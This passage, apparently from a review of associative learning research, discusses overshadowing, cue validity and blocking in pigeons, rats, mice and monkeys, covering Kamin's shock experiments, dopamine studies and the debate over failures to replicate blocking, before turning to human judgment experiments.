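In 1977, researchers repeated the tone training with the key lit for some pigeons and dark for others. With the lit key, the gradients were shallow, showing that the tone had again gained little control. With the dark key, pecking peaked at the training pitch and declined at higher and lower pitches. The table shows these curves alongside those from Jenkins and Harrison's other groups.

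| Training | Key | Responding across pitches |
|---|---|---|
| Food during a 1,000-hertz tone, no contrasting periods | Lit | Flat or nearly flat |
| Food during a 1,000-hertz tone, no contrasting periods | Dark | Peak at 1,000 hertz |
| Food during the tone, none in silence | Lit | Peak near 1,000 hertz |
| Food during 1,000 hertz, none during 950 hertz | Lit | Peak near 1,000 hertz |

The first two rows are the clearest case of overshadowing flattening a gradient. The tone accompanied food in both groups, and only the light on the key differed. Pigeons can evidently hear pitch well enough and learn about it without a contrasting tone, so it was the light that kept pitch from gaining control.

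The last two rows show another way to give the tone control over responding. When the key is also lit during periods without food, only the tone predicts food. The Rescorla-Wagner rule also predicts that the tone will gain control in this case. An experimenter can therefore give an overshadowed cue control by removing the competing cue or making it uninformative.

The repeat does not explain why the light overshadowed the tone. Pigeons find their food by sight, which may make any light more salient to them than a tone. But the light also came from the spot the bird had to peck, and a light elsewhere in the box might have overshadowed the tone less.

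### Intensity and speed of learning

Pavlov described overshadowing in dogs. After training with a strong and a weak stimulus together, a dog salivated to the strong one alone about as much as to the pair, and little or not at all to the weak one. But the weak stimulus could produce plenty of saliva in a dog trained on it alone.

In 1976, Mackintosh varied the relative intensity of a light and a noise that rats learned to fear. The light overshadowed a faint noise but not a loud one, and a loud noise overshadowed the light. Intensity here means physical energy, which is loudness for a sound and mainly brightness or size for a light. Sosa and Treviño note that how easily a cue is detected also depends on how much it stands out from its surroundings, so a dim light in a dark box may be more salient than a brighter one in daylight.

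Theodor (1965), in a thesis at McMaster University, held one part of a compound constant and varied the intensity of the other. Animals learned about the compound faster when the varied part was more intense. In most cases the effects of the two parts added together. Overshadowing occurred only when one part was much weaker than the other, as judged by the speed of conditioning. Salience measured this way can help predict overshadowing, because an experimenter can time learning about each cue separately before training the compound.

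The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts a smoother pattern than the one Theodor reports. Two equally salient cues should each end with half the strength they would have reached alone, so each should overshadow the other. The amount of training may explain the difference. Early in training, the two cues have used up little of the available strength, so their effects add without much competition. Later, the limit on their combined strength makes them compete more.

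Researchers can also estimate a cue's salience in advance from how untrained animals respond to it. Kaye and Pearce, whose work Sosa and Treviño review, saw untrained rats rear up toward a bulb when it came on, or touch it with their snouts or paws. The rats did this less as the light grew familiar and more once it signaled food, as one would expect if the behavior tracked salience. Cues from different senses are harder to compare this way. Holland found that sounds made untrained rats startle or jerk their heads, and nobody knows how to equate those responses with touching a bulb. Speed of learning puts a light and a sound on the same scale, though it takes longer to measure.

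When a display has more than two usable features, more of them fail to gain control over behavior. Lea and Wills (2008), in *Use of multiple dimensions in learned discriminations*, review experiments in which several dimensions predicted food equally well and a bird had to use all of them to be right every time. Lea, Lohmann and Ryan gave pigeons drawings of imaginary seeds that varied in five ways, including elongation, spot size and the shape of the ends. One of the five dimensions never came to control pecking, although the pigeons learned about it without particular difficulty when it was the only one that mattered. In a similar task with chickens, color gained control quickly, and the researchers could barely detect any control by the other four dimensions.

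These birds kept neglecting a dimension even though this made them less accurate, whereas Reynolds's pigeons had equally good solutions to choose from. Lea and Wills conclude that the dimensions a bird uses may be far from the best ones available. Ease of learning probably has a large influence on which dimensions they use. In Lea and Wills's laboratory, pigeons learned to tell red from green in one or two sessions but needed five to ten for simple sets of pictures and sometimes 40 or more for complex tasks.

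### When one cue predicts better than another

Wagner, Logan, Haberlandt and Price ran the original relative-validity experiments in 1968, with rats and rabbits. The shared cue was a light, which always appeared with one of two tones. The outcome followed the light half the time in both groups, but animals responded to the light much less in the group where the tones predicted which trials would have the outcome. A cue's control over responding therefore depends on what other cues are present and how well they predict the outcome, as well as on how often the outcome follows the cue itself.

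A later comparison suggests that even this is not enough. *The fate of redundant cues* reports an experiment in which rats received four kinds of trial, mixed together: A with food, A and X with food, B and Y with food, and C and Y without food. X is redundant because A already predicts the food, and Y is uninformative because it appears equally often with and without food. If all the cues are equally salient, the Rescorla-Wagner rule gives X a final strength of 0 and Y a strength of 1/3, by the same arithmetic as in the relative-validity design. The rats responded more to X than to Y. Earlier experiments had found this too, but their rats had seen Y more often than X. This experiment evened out the exposure by showing A and X together twice as often as each of the other trial types, and the difference remained. The rule therefore predicts the wrong order for the two cues, and changing the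 overall learning rate doesn't correct it.

One possible explanation is that X always preceded food, while Y preceded it only half the time, and that this difference in frequency affected the rats more than the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts. Another is that the rats paid less attention to Y because it was uninformative.

A cue can also lose control it once had. In *Attention Shifts in a Maintained Discrimination*, Blough (1969) presented pigeons with lights of different wavelengths together with sounds of different frequencies, and rewarded pecking during only one combination, so the birds had to use both cues. Blough then held one cue constant at its rewarded value while the other kept varying. In later tests, the constant cue had lost much of its control over pecking.

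The correct light was still present whenever food came, but it no longer distinguished rewarded displays from unrewarded ones. Mackintosh's theory accounts for the light's loss of control directly, because the varying cue is now the better predictor and attention moves toward it. With fixed salience, the Rescorla-Wagner rule could produce a milder loss, in which the varying cue takes over more of the prediction while the constant cue's own strength stays about the same. On either account, two animals that have mastered the same task can differ in which cues control their behavior if one has recently trained on a narrower range of examples.

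### Cues that animals learned about without showing it

When an animal responds weakly to a cue tested alone, it may never have learned about the cue, or it may have learned something the test did not bring out. To distinguish these possibilities, Wilkie and Masson added a phase to Reynolds's procedure. Their pigeons first learned to peck at one compound of shape and color and not at another. In the usual unrewarded test of the four separate parts, each bird pecked almost entirely at the color that had been paired with food. From this test alone, an experimenter would have concluded that the birds had ignored shape.

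Wilkie and Masson then gave food for pecking at the triangle or the circle. The birds learned faster to peck at the shape that had been part of the rewarded compound. They may have learned to peck at that shape or to avoid the unrewarded one, but in either case they had learned something about shape during the earlier training that did not show up in the unrewarded test.

There is some direct evidence for learned avoidance. Vila and Monroy report that when Kendall and Mills placed the unrewarded shape on top of the rewarded color, pecking at the color fell. The shape had come to suppress pecking, but testing each shape alone would not reveal this, because birds in these experiments peck so little at either one. Rodewald made a related criticism of Reynolds's results in 1979. The bird that followed color pecked at neither shape, so its record doesn't show whether it had disregarded a shape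 or learned not to peck it.

An animal can also learn about a cue without its choices showing it. For decades, experimenters trained rats to leap from a jumping stand toward one of two cards. Many rats came to jump to the same side every time, though the side had nothing to do with the food. Krechevsky took this as evidence that an animal can attend to only one dimension at a time. According to Lea and Wills, later researchers found that while a rat's choices still followed the side, other aspects of its behavior had begun to depend on the correct cue. The cue's control over behavior was usually weak and partial, but it was more than Krechevsky's theory allowed.

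The more surprising evidence comes from extinction, in which the experimenter repeatedly presents a trained cue without the outcome. As described earlier, extinguishing a strong cue restored rats' fear of the cue it had overshadowed. Denniston and colleagues found the same recovery with sensory preconditioning, in which animals first experience neutral events together and later learn that one of them precedes something unpleasant. The recovery therefore does not require the two cues to have competed to predict a shock from the start.

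Their last experiment tested whether the recovered cue could also block learning about a new one. The recovered cue did so only after the overshadowing cue had been extinguished. Before that it failed to, as one would expect of a cue with little strength. A change only in the rats' readiness to respond would not explain this effect on new learning.

The effect of low validity also appears to be reversible. *Effect of Relative Stimulus Validity* (1995) repeated Wagner and colleagues' comparison using rats that stopped licking when a cue signaled danger. Extinguishing the better predictor raised responding to the weaker cue, but only when the two had been trained together, so the rats had not become generally more fearful. The experimenters concluded that the original training had impaired performance but not learning.

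That conclusion is plausible, but under Van Hamme and Wasserman's revision of the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the rats could instead have learned to fear the weaker cue during the extinction. Even the blocking result fits both accounts, because the weaker cue is already strong when the new cue arrives. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter would need evidence of how strong the weaker cue was before the extinction began. Wilkie and Masson's result doesn't quite provide this, because the birds had already seen the rewarded color without food during the unrewarded test. An experimenter could avoid this problem by rewarding the neglected cue straight after training and measuring how fast the animal learns.

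A prediction of the comparator hypothesis also failed in *The fate of redundant cues*. After the first tests, the rats received A without food and Y with food. According to the hypothesis, this should have strengthened responding to X, which had appeared with A, and weakened responding to B, which had appeared with Y. The rats had responded more to B than to X before this training, and they still did afterward. Recovery does occur in some laboratories, but an experimenter can't count on it whenever a dominant cue stops predicting the outcome.

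### Overshadowing after one trial

James and Wagner reported in 1980 that overshadowing can occur after a single trial, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule rules out. They took this as evidence of distributive processing, in which an animal divides a limited processing capacity among the cues present. A second cue would then reduce the processing of the first even before the animal had learned to predict the outcome.

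Other data fit the rule better. *Intraperitoneal sertraline and fluvoxamine increase contextual fear conditioning*, a study of antidepressants in rats, also compared animals trained on a light alone with animals trained on a light and a noise together. The experimenters measured fear by how much a cue suppressed licking. After the first conditioning session, the light suppressed licking about equally in both groups. After the second, it suppressed licking much more in the rats trained on the light alone. The drugs did not change this effect. Error correction would produce overshadowing that appears only with further training.

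The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Overshadowing after one trial is a difference between two weak responses, so an experiment can easily miss it. When it does appear, some of it may arise because the animal has met A and B together only once and is then tested on B alone. To estimate how much, an experiment could train animals on B alone and test them on A and B together. These animals would also face a change between training and test, but no second cue would have competed with B during training. If they responded as strongly as animals trained and tested on B alone, the change would be a poor explanation for one-trial overshadowing.

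A learner may already favor one cue within its first few encounters. This matters for forecasting because an experimenter who estimates that cue's salience from slow changes late in training would then underestimate it.

### When the winner depends on the outcome

Experiments on taste and illness give stronger evidence that a cue's salience alone does not predict how much an animal learns about it. In 1966, Garcia and Koelling gave thirsty rats flavored water, and each lick set off a flash of light and a click. Some of the rats later became ill, and others received a shock. The experimenters then tested the taste separately from the light and sound. Rats that had been ill avoided the flavored water but drank plain water accompanied by the flashes and clicks. Rats that had been shocked did the reverse.

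Only the outcome differed between the two groups, but the dominant cue changed. Assigning each cue a fixed salience cannot produce this result. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a taste that is more salient than a light has the advantage for every outcome, because changing β, the learning rate tied to the outcome, speeds or slows learning about both cues without changing their order. To fit the rats' results, the rule needs a separate rate for each pairing of a cue with an outcome.

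The pairings also differ between species. According to the Louisiana chapter, birds seem to link illness with how food looks. Someone using the rats' ranking of cues would expect a bird to avoid a flavor, when it might avoid a color instead.

Potentiation, in which a salient taste helps a weak odor gain control, is a more serious problem for the rule. Under the rule, this can't happen when both cues are new, because any strength the taste gains reduces the prediction error available to strengthen the odor.

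A common explanation is that the rats link the odor with the taste, so the odor later reminds them of the taste, and the taste reminds them of the illness. In the comparator hypothesis, a cue is also linked to the outcome indirectly through its companion, but this indirect link reduces responding. Whether a link between two cues increases or reduces responding to the weaker one apparently depends on the kind of cue and outcome, and none of the rules in the earlier table predicts which will happen.

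Salience measured in advance can still be useful if the test uses the same species and outcome as the training whose results are being predicted. A ranking of cues obtained with food may not hold when the outcome is shock.

### Why birds in the same experiment differ

Reynolds's two birds followed different cues after the same training. Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026), in *Focused and distributed*, studied such differences in six pigeons. The birds sorted displays of five colored circles into two categories by pecking one of two buttons. One circle always indicated the correct category. Each of the other four indicated it on three of every four displays, and exactly one of them was misleading in every display.

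A pigeon could be right every time by using only the perfect predictor, or by ignoring that circle and going with the majority of the other four. Using just one of the imperfect predictors would make it right 75% of the time. The birds had to reach 90% on both categories before the final tests, which they could do with either of the first two strategies.

The researchers measured attention in two ways. They recorded where on the display each bird pecked before it chose, without requiring it to peck at the circles. They also removed or recombined the circles and fitted a model to the bird's choices. The model assumes that a pigeon remembers the training displays and sorts a new one according to how similar it is to them. The similarity of two displays is

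similarity = e^(−c × d)

where c is the bird's general ability to tell displays apart and d is the distance between the displays, found by adding up their differences on the five circles after multiplying each difference by an attention weight. If a bird's choices change when one circle changes but not when the others do, the fitted weight for that circle is high. The spread of the weights then indicates whether the bird relied on one circle or several.

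Earlier studies from the same laboratory had seemed to conflict. Pigeons directed more and more of their pecks at the relevant features when only some features were useful, but when all the features had some value, a model fitted to the pigeons' choices showed attention spread over several of them. In the new experiment, Castro and colleagues found both focused and distributed attention profiles among their pigeons.

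The Rescorla-Wagner rule suggests why small differences between birds could have large effects in this task, though Castro and colleagues don't make the calculation. If the two categories are scored as 1 and −1 and all five circles are equally salient, the perfect predictor ends with a strength of 0.5 and each of the others with 0.25. A training display adds up to 0.5 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 1, as it should.

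In some test displays, the perfect predictor points one way and three of the four imperfect circles point the other. The total is then 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.75 = 0, and the bird has no basis for a choice. Doubling the salience of the perfect predictor raises the total to 1/3, so the bird follows that circle. Halving its salience lowers the total to −1/3, so the bird follows the majority. Two pigeons that learned the training displays equally well could therefore make opposite choices on these displays if they differ modestly in how strongly they notice one color.

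The researchers trained two pigeons on each of three sets of displays, which differed in their colors and in the position of the perfect predictor. This protects the average result from a preference for one color or place, but differences between birds trained on different sets may come partly from the displays.

### Inferring from a few animals

An element test can be informative even with a single animal. A pigeon may peck hundreds of times in a session, so a large difference between its pecking at red and at a triangle is unlikely to be chance. Reynolds needed only two pigeons, one that pecked mainly at red and one that pecked mainly at the triangle, to show that pigeons can solve the same problem in different ways.

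Reynolds's two pigeons, one that followed color and one that followed shape, are too few to show how common each pattern is. If 90% of pigeons follow color in this task, a random pair would still include one of each 18% of the time, so his result is compatible with the later experiments in which color dominated. Agreement among a few birds is also weak evidence. Even if 39% of pigeons followed shape, six out of six birds would follow color about 5% of the time.

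Testing more animals would narrow these ranges but would not solve the problem that Wilkie and Masson exposed. If sixty pigeons ignored the triangle in an unrewarded test, that would show that shape rarely controls pecking under those conditions, but any number of them might still have learned which shape went with food. A rewarded phase can reveal that learning, even in a small group. It must come after the unrewarded test, because once the birds have earned food for pecking at a shape alone, their pecking no longer shows which feature controlled it after the original training.

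## Animals trained on one cue before a second is added

Blocking experiments train an animal on one cue before adding a second. If the first cue keeps control of the animal's behavior, the order of training might be enough to predict which cue the animal will generalize along, without a separate measurement of salience. Blocking appeared almost total in the original experiments, but some later experiments found none. The debate over why has centered on details of training that anyone making such a prediction would also need to know.

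### Noise, light and shock

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, trained hungry rats to press a bar for food. Shocks then began to arrive at the end of a three-minute signal, whatever the rat was doing. The signal was a white noise, a light in the ceiling of an otherwise dark chamber, or both together. A frightened rat presses less, so Kamin measured fear by comparing the presses during the signal with those in the three minutes before it:

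suppression ratio = presses during the signal / (presses before it + presses during it)

A rat that ignores the signal scores 0.50 and one that stops pressing scores 0, so a low score means strong learning. The table gives each group's median when the light first came on alone. The numbers in parentheses are how many trials included a shock, at four a day.

| Group | Training | Score for the light |
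|---|---|---|
| Compound only | Noise and light (8) | 0.05 |
| Blocked | Noise (16), then noise and light (8) | 0.45 |
| Reversed order | Noise and light (8), then noise (16) | 0.25 |
| Noise only | Noise (24) | 0.44 |

The light stopped nearly all pressing in rats trained only on the compound. It had little effect on the blocked rats, although they had received just as many shocks after it. They scored about the same as rats that had never seen the light before the test, so as far as this measure could show, they had learned nothing about it.

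The blocked rats had also received three times as many shocks as the compound-only rats. The reversed-order group helps rule this out as the explanation, because it had the same trials as the blocked group but feared the light more. It feared the light less than the compound-only rats did, which Kamin attributed to the four days between its last trial with the light and the test.

Swapping the cues gave the same pattern. Rats trained first on the light showed no sign of having learned about the noise. Yet at these intensities, every rat trained on the compound from the start showed some fear of each cue. Both cues were therefore easy enough to learn about, and which one the rats came to fear depended on the order of training.

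### How much of a head start a cue needs

In *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, a companion paper, Kamin varied the length of each phase. After four trials with the noise alone, the light scored 0.26, about halfway between its scores after no such trials and after 16. Tripling the compound trials from 8 to 24 made no difference, and the light still scored 0.45. Both results agree with the blocking formula given earlier, in which only the first phase matters.

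Blocking depended on whether the rats still expected shock after the noise when the light was added, not on whether they had once learned about the noise. Kamin gave some rats four trials pairing the noise with shock, then played the noise 12 times without shock before starting the compound. The light then scored 0.10, so blocking had nearly disappeared. When the 12 unshocked trials came after the compound training instead, the rats showed no fear of the light. Denniston and colleagues restored fear of an overshadowed cue by extinguishing the stronger cue after training, so Kamin's result is another failure to find that recovery.

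Louder noises blocked learning about the light more. The light scored 0.21 after training with a 50-decibel noise, 0.34 after 60 decibels and 0.42 after 80, with higher scores meaning less fear. But the rats had also learned less fear of the 50-decibel noise than of the louder ones by the time the light was added, so Kamin declined to attribute the result to loud noises drowning out the light. Within the 50-decibel group, the rats that were least afraid on the early trials with both cues later feared the light most, which would be expected if blocking depends on how well the first cue already predicts the shock.

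The timing of the first cue also mattered. In another experiment, rats that already feared the noise learned that a three-minute light ended in shock. A five-second burst of noise just before the shock slowed this learning as much as switching the light off for those five seconds. A burst when the light first came on had no such effect, nor did a burst just before the shock in rats new to the noise.

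Earlier training on one cue could even keep rats from learning which trials were dangerous. Kamin arranged for shock to follow the noise and light together but not the noise alone. Rats new to both cues learned the difference within 16 trials, and the light alone then scored 0.13. Rats that had first learned to fear the noise feared both kinds of trial equally throughout the 16 trials. Afterward they showed no fear of the light, even though it was the only difference between the two kinds. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, as shown earlier, such trials should eventually give the light all the control. But evidence against a cue may take longer to work in rats already trained on that cue than in new learners.

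### Whether the rats noticed the light

The rats noticed the light, contrary to Kamin's first idea that the noise fully occupied their attention. For 153 rats, the median score rose from 0.02 on the last trial with the noise alone to 0.15 on the first compound trial. The light had disturbed them before they could learn anything from the shock on that trial. When the light signaled that no shock was coming, the rats needed only one trial to start using it.

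He then looked for learning too slight for the ordinary test to detect, much as Wilkie and Masson later did with pigeons. After the usual blocking procedure, some rats received four trials in which the light alone was paired with shock, and their median score over those trials was 0.28. Rats that had not seen the light before these trials scored 0.38, so the blocked rats had learned something about it. But a group that had seen the light on only one compound trial also scored 0.28, so all the detectable learning had happened on the first of the eight compound trials.

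Mackintosh's theory and the Pearce-Hall theory both predict roughly this pattern. The pattern does not rule out the Rescorla-Wagner rule, because the rats' disturbed behavior suggests that they were less certain of the shock on that trial, which would have left some prediction error to learn from. Distinguishing between the accounts would require the single-trial comparison described earlier, with a group that had no first phase.

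### Changing the shock

If the light is redundant because the noise already predicts the shock, changing the shock when the light is added should restore learning about the light. Kamin trained rats on the noise with a 1-milliampere shock and raised it to 4 milliamperes when he added the light. The light then scored 0.14, compared with 0.45 in the standard blocked group. A third group received 4 milliamperes throughout and scored 0.36, which was not reliably different from the standard group. The change in the shock, rather than its strength alone, therefore restored learning about the light, an effect called unblocking.

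Kamin concluded that an animal will do the "mental work" of connecting an outcome with what came just before only if the outcome is surprising. Rescorla and Wagner put that idea into an equation as prediction error.

Rats also learned about the light when the compound trials included a second kind of surprise, an extra shock five seconds after the usual one. The extra shock didn't speed up learning in untrained rats, so it apparently wasn't acting as a stronger punishment. Kamin thought it might have made the rats look back over the trial that had just ended, but acknowledged that it could instead have made them more alert on the next one.

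He also used blocking to explain overshadowing. When rats were trained on the light together with a faint, 50-decibel noise, the light scored 0.03 and the noise 0.42. In separate groups, rats trained on the light alone were fully afraid of it by the fifth trial, before rats trained on the noise alone had learned much. When the two cues were presented together, the light could therefore have become a good predictor first and blocked the noise. With a 4-milliampere shock, rats learned about both cues within a few trials, and the overshadowing disappeared.

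Kamin proposed that an experimenter could predict overshadowing from how fast separate groups learn about each cue, which agrees with Theodor's results. But the disappearance of overshadowing has another possible explanation. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a stronger shock raises the total strength available but doesn't change each cue's share. A small share of a large total may be enough to stop a rat pressing, so the light may still have dominated even though the test didn't show it.

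### Dopamine at the moment of reward

Some neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical messenger, and fire in bursts when a reward is better than expected. In 2001, Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz recorded from such neurons in monkeys during a blocking experiment. Juice followed one picture but not another. The experimenters then paired each picture with a new one, and juice followed both pairs. When the new pictures later appeared alone, the monkeys licked in anticipation of juice mainly when they saw the one that had been paired with the unrewarded picture, and the neurons also responded mainly to that one.

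Recordings show that the activity of dopamine neurons correlates with prediction error, but not that it causes learning. Steinberg and colleagues tested this in 2013 in rats whose dopamine neurons had been genetically altered to fire in response to light from an optical fiber. The rats learned that a sound predicted sugar water, and the experimenters then added a visual cue. Ordinarily, the earlier training with the sound would have blocked learning about the visual cue. In some rats, the experimenters made the neurons fire just as the sugar water arrived on trials with both cues. These rats later looked for sugar water during the visual cue more than rats whose neurons had been made to fire at other times.

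A burst of dopamine at the time of reward can cause an animal to learn about a cue it would otherwise neglect. This supports an error signal more strongly than the behavior alone does, because the experimenters changed neither the cues nor the sugar water. But it is still unclear what the burst does. Rats will work to have these neurons stimulated, so the burst may have acted as an extra reward, just as Kamin's stronger shock acted as an extra punishment. It may also have raised the rats' attention on later trials, an alternative that Kamin could not exclude for the extra shock. The result also doesn't show that ordinary blocking occurs because the burst is missing, since an artificial burst could overcome a block that had some other cause.

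### Blocking in pigeons that work for food

The rats in Kamin's experiments could not control the shock. An agent that earns points by acting is more like a pigeon that pecks for food, and vom Saal (1967) looked for blocking in such pigeons in *Blocking the Acquisition of Stimulus Control in Operant Discrimination Learning*. Jenkins, whose earlier work with Harrison had produced the flat gradients for pitch, supervised the research.

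Four groups of six birds had different training in the first phase, which had no tone or noise. In the second phase, all the birds had the same task for 11 sessions. Four pecks at a pale red key during a tone brought food, and pecks at a pale green key during a noise brought nothing. The birds could use the color, the sound or both. After the second phase, vom Saal tested every combination of the colors and sounds without food and divided the number of pecks during the tone by the total during the tone and the noise. A score of 0.5 means that the sound did not control pecking, and a score of 1 means that the bird pecked only during the tone.

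| First phase, 15 sessions | Average control by the sound |
|---|---|
| Food for pecking red, none for pecking green | 0.58 |
| No training | 0.75 |
| Food for pecking red on every trial, no green | 0.90 |
| Food for pecking red on half of the trials, no green | 0.72 |

The birds that had already learned to use color gained the least from the sound. Their average excludes one of the six birds, which never learned the color task. The other groups show that neither training in general nor going without food on half the trials caused the deficit.

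Limits on pecking rate could also explain the low score. A bird strongly controlled by color may peck as fast as it can at red and not at all at green, so the sound could not change its rate even if the bird had learned about it. To check, vom Saal included a white key, at which the birds pecked at a moderate rate. Within each group, the birds most controlled by color were not consistently the least controlled by sound, and vom Saal judged this explanation very unlikely.

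Three smaller experiments with 20 other pigeons reversed the order, training the birds on sound before adding color, but the results were inconclusive. A clear result would have been most useful to a forecaster here, because color is probably the more salient cue for a pigeon looking at a key, and only this order sets an early, less salient cue against a later, more salient one.

### Which comparison shows blocking

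Blocking is a loss of control relative to a comparison group, so its size depends on which group the experimenter chooses. In the pigeon results, if control is measured as how far a score is above 0.5, the blocked birds showed 64% less control than birds that received food for pecking red on half of the trials, and 81% less than birds that received it every time.

vom Saal noticed a similar pattern in earlier experiments with pigeons. Miles had found scores of 0.55 for blocked birds and 0.89 for comparison birds, and Johnson had found 0.64 and 0.93. Neither had given the comparison birds a first phase that matched the blocked birds' experience of reward. Chase, who had given them one, found only 0.56 and 0.65. The experiments differed in other ways, but this suggests that some of the apparent blocking in the first two came from the unequal training.

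*The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, by Maes, Boddez and colleagues, is the most careful discussion of the problem. The table lists the usual choices, where A is the first cue, B is the added cue and C is a different cue.

| First phase for the comparison group | What else could produce a difference in B |
|---|---|
| None | These animals have met the outcome less often and may be less used to it |
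| The outcome, without a signal | The animals may come to expect the outcome in that place, which can raise responding at the test |
| A, without the outcome | A later overshadows B less than a new cue would, so B gains more than usual |
| C, followed by the outcome | If C resembles A, learning about C may carry over to A, so that A blocks B here too |

Kamin's main comparison was with rats that had no first phase. The dopamine recordings used the third kind of comparison within each monkey, since one of the original pictures came without juice. Maes and colleagues point out that a difference between the two added cues in that design could arise because one lost strength through blocking, because the other gained strength from having a partner that had been a poor predictor, or both. The Rescorla-Wagner rule explains the loss but has no mechanism for the gain.

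Training the comparison group on C is the fairest choice, because both groups experience the outcome equally often and A is new to the comparison group when the compound begins. Its one weakness is that C resembles A, which makes blocking harder to detect. Evidence of blocking is therefore more convincing with this comparison than without it. If no blocking is found, experimenters need to check that the animals could tell A and C apart.

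### Fifteen failures

In 2016, Maes and colleagues published 15 experiments that used this comparison, conducted in Leuven and Los Angeles. They wanted a dependable procedure for studying the brain and had not expected problems.

| Experiments | Animals in each | Measure | First and added cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 20 to 24 mice | Fear interrupts poking for food | A light and a sound, in either order |
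| 5 and 6 | 24 rats | Fear interrupts pressing for sugar water | Two sounds |
| 7 to 10 | 8 rats | Fear interrupts pressing for water | Two sounds |
| 11 to 14 | 12 or 24 rats | Head entries to look for food | Two sounds |
| 15 | 60 rats | Head entries to look for food | A sound, then a light |

None of the experiments produced a statistically significant blocking effect. The last was an exact repeat of a published experiment by Taylor and colleagues, with the plan registered in advance and enough rats to have a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

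An experiment can fail to reach significance simply because it was too small. Maes and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The combined data from the 15 experiments were about eight times as probable if there was no blocking as if there was. Four experiments provided substantial evidence against blocking on their own, and the rest were ambiguous.

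The researchers still concluded that blocking is real. Some of them had found it before, and when they combined 11 of those earlier effects with the 15 new experiments, the Bayes factor favored blocking by more than 100 to 1. They concluded that the effect depends on conditions nobody has properly identified, and that journals have probably made it look more reliable by publishing mostly the successes.

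The exact replication is weaker evidence about blocking than its size suggests, because neither group looked for food during the light at test, so the blocked rats could not respond less than the comparison group. The sound had evidently overshadowed the light in both groups, since the rats began to respond to the light once it signaled food on its own. The replication still counts as a failure to reproduce Taylor and colleagues' result, because their comparison rats had responded to the light.

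### The argument over the failures

In *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* (2018), Soto replied that most of these results should not be surprising. Both cues were sounds in ten of the experiments (5 to 14). Several recent theories hold that animals tend to treat similar cues as a single pattern when they occur together, which weakens blocking much as it does in Pearce's configural theory. Soto had published simulations showing this two years before the failures appeared, though he acknowledged that no experiment had tested the prediction directly.

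In three of the other five experiments, the comparison animals hardly responded to the added cue, the same problem as in the exact repeat. In the remaining two, mice learned about a light before a tone was added. Soto suggested that the mice found tones much more salient than lights, and cited work by LoLordo and colleagues in which lights did not easily block tones that signaled shock.

In *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues objected that theories of learning make conflicting predictions. The comparator hypothesis, for example, predicts more blocking when an animal links the two cues closely, and similar cues should be easy to link. The theories Soto used predict weaker blocking for two sounds, but they predict no blocking only if the animal treats the sounds as a pattern to an extreme degree, and they give no way to tell in advance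 when that will happen. Other laboratories have often found blocking with two cues from the same sense. Two of Soto's three models also predict weak responding to the added sound in both groups, but the rats in these experiments responded strongly.

Soto also thought that a reduced effect could easily go undetected in groups this small. Maes and colleagues answered that each of the ten experiments had at least a 70% chance of detecting an effect of the published size. If so, all ten would fail to detect it about six times in a million. But this estimate relies on published effect sizes, which will be too large if journals favor positive results. If the true chance of detection were 20%, all ten would fail 11% of the time.

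Soto's explanation of the ten experiments is reasonable, but it accounts for weaker blocking better than for its absence. The obvious test would use one procedure in one laboratory and vary only whether the added cue comes from the same sense as the first. Until someone runs that test, forecasters should be wary of expecting strong blocking between two similar features.

### Training past the plateau

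Sanderson, Jones and Austen (2016) tested this condition directly in *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking*. They trained mice to expect a sugar pellet after a ten-second cue and counted how often the mice put their heads into the food tray. Groups of 16 mice had 0, 80 or 200 trials with the first cue before the second was added.

When the first cue was a light and the second a noise, 200 first-phase trials produced blocking but 80 did not. Yet by the end of that phase, the mice with 80 trials were responding to the light about as much as those with 200. Sanderson and colleagues concluded that the mice had kept learning about the light after their behavior stopped improving. When the noise came first, it blocked the light after either amount of training.

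Soto used the light-first result to explain the two remaining failures with mice. The comparison is loose, because those mice were trained with shock and had far fewer trials, but their results are consistent with it. The light-first result also bears on whether salient cues resist blocking, which learning rules disagree about. The noise seems to resist blocking, since it blocked the light but the light didn't block it. However, swapping the cues changes the salience of the first cue as well as the second. A faint first cue would also be slower to reach full strength, which could itself explain why it failed to block the noise.

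### When to bet on the first cue

A learner will probably generalize along the first cue if it has trained on that cue well beyond the point at which performance levels off, and if the cue still predicts the outcome when the second is added. This is more likely still if the first cue is also the more salient, as color probably was for vom Saal's pigeons and noise for Sanderson's mice. More compound training should not change the prediction, provided the two cues still agree and the outcome stays the same.

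The prediction that a learner will generalize along the first cue is much less reliable after a short first phase, or when the learner has stopped expecting the outcome after that cue. It is also less reliable if the outcome changes when the second cue appears. Someone who introduced a new feature into training and raised the reward at the same time would be repeating Kamin's unblocking experiment. Trials on which the first cue predicts the wrong outcome should shift control to the second, but Kamin's rats had not begun to shift after 16 such trials.

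A cue can be partly blocked and still win a cue-conflict test. Suppose that the first phase brings A to a third of its full strength and that B, which is four times as salient, then takes four-fifths of what remains. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, A ends at 0.47 and B at 0.53. Blocking has left B a third below the 0.8 it would have reached without the first phase, but B would still narrowly win the test. Under the same rule, B can't overtake A if A is already past half of its full strength when B is added, however salient B is. It is hard to know when A has reached that point, because Sanderson and colleagues' mice had stopped improving on the light after 80 trials and the light still failed to block the noise.

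## Experiments with people

People can follow instructions and say what they have learned, so most experiments on overshadowing and blocking in people measure judgments rather than pecks or bar presses. In the usual task, the participant plays an allergist. Each trial shows one or two foods that a patient has eaten and whether an allergic reaction followed. After several dozen trials, the participant rates how likely each food is to cause a reaction. Some versions replace the foods with warning signs on a machine and the reaction with an imaginary electric shock.

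Experimenters can also use these tasks to change what people believe about causes in general while keeping the training on the critical cues the same. They can then test whether people show blocking because of how people form associations or how they reason.

### Overshadowing and blocking in judgments

In *Category Relevance Attenuates Overshadowing in Human Predictive Learning*, 99 people learned which signs on a machine meant a shock. Each sign was a plain color, a black Chinese character, or a character on a colored square. The experimenters excluded anyone who knew Chinese. Participants saw each sign eight times and then rated every color and character separately, from 0 for "definitely no shock" to 100 for "definitely shock." On average, they rated a color 14.5 points lower if it had signaled shock together with a character than if it had signaled shock alone. For characters, the difference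 was 16.3 points. Both effects were moderate, at about 0.44 standard deviations.

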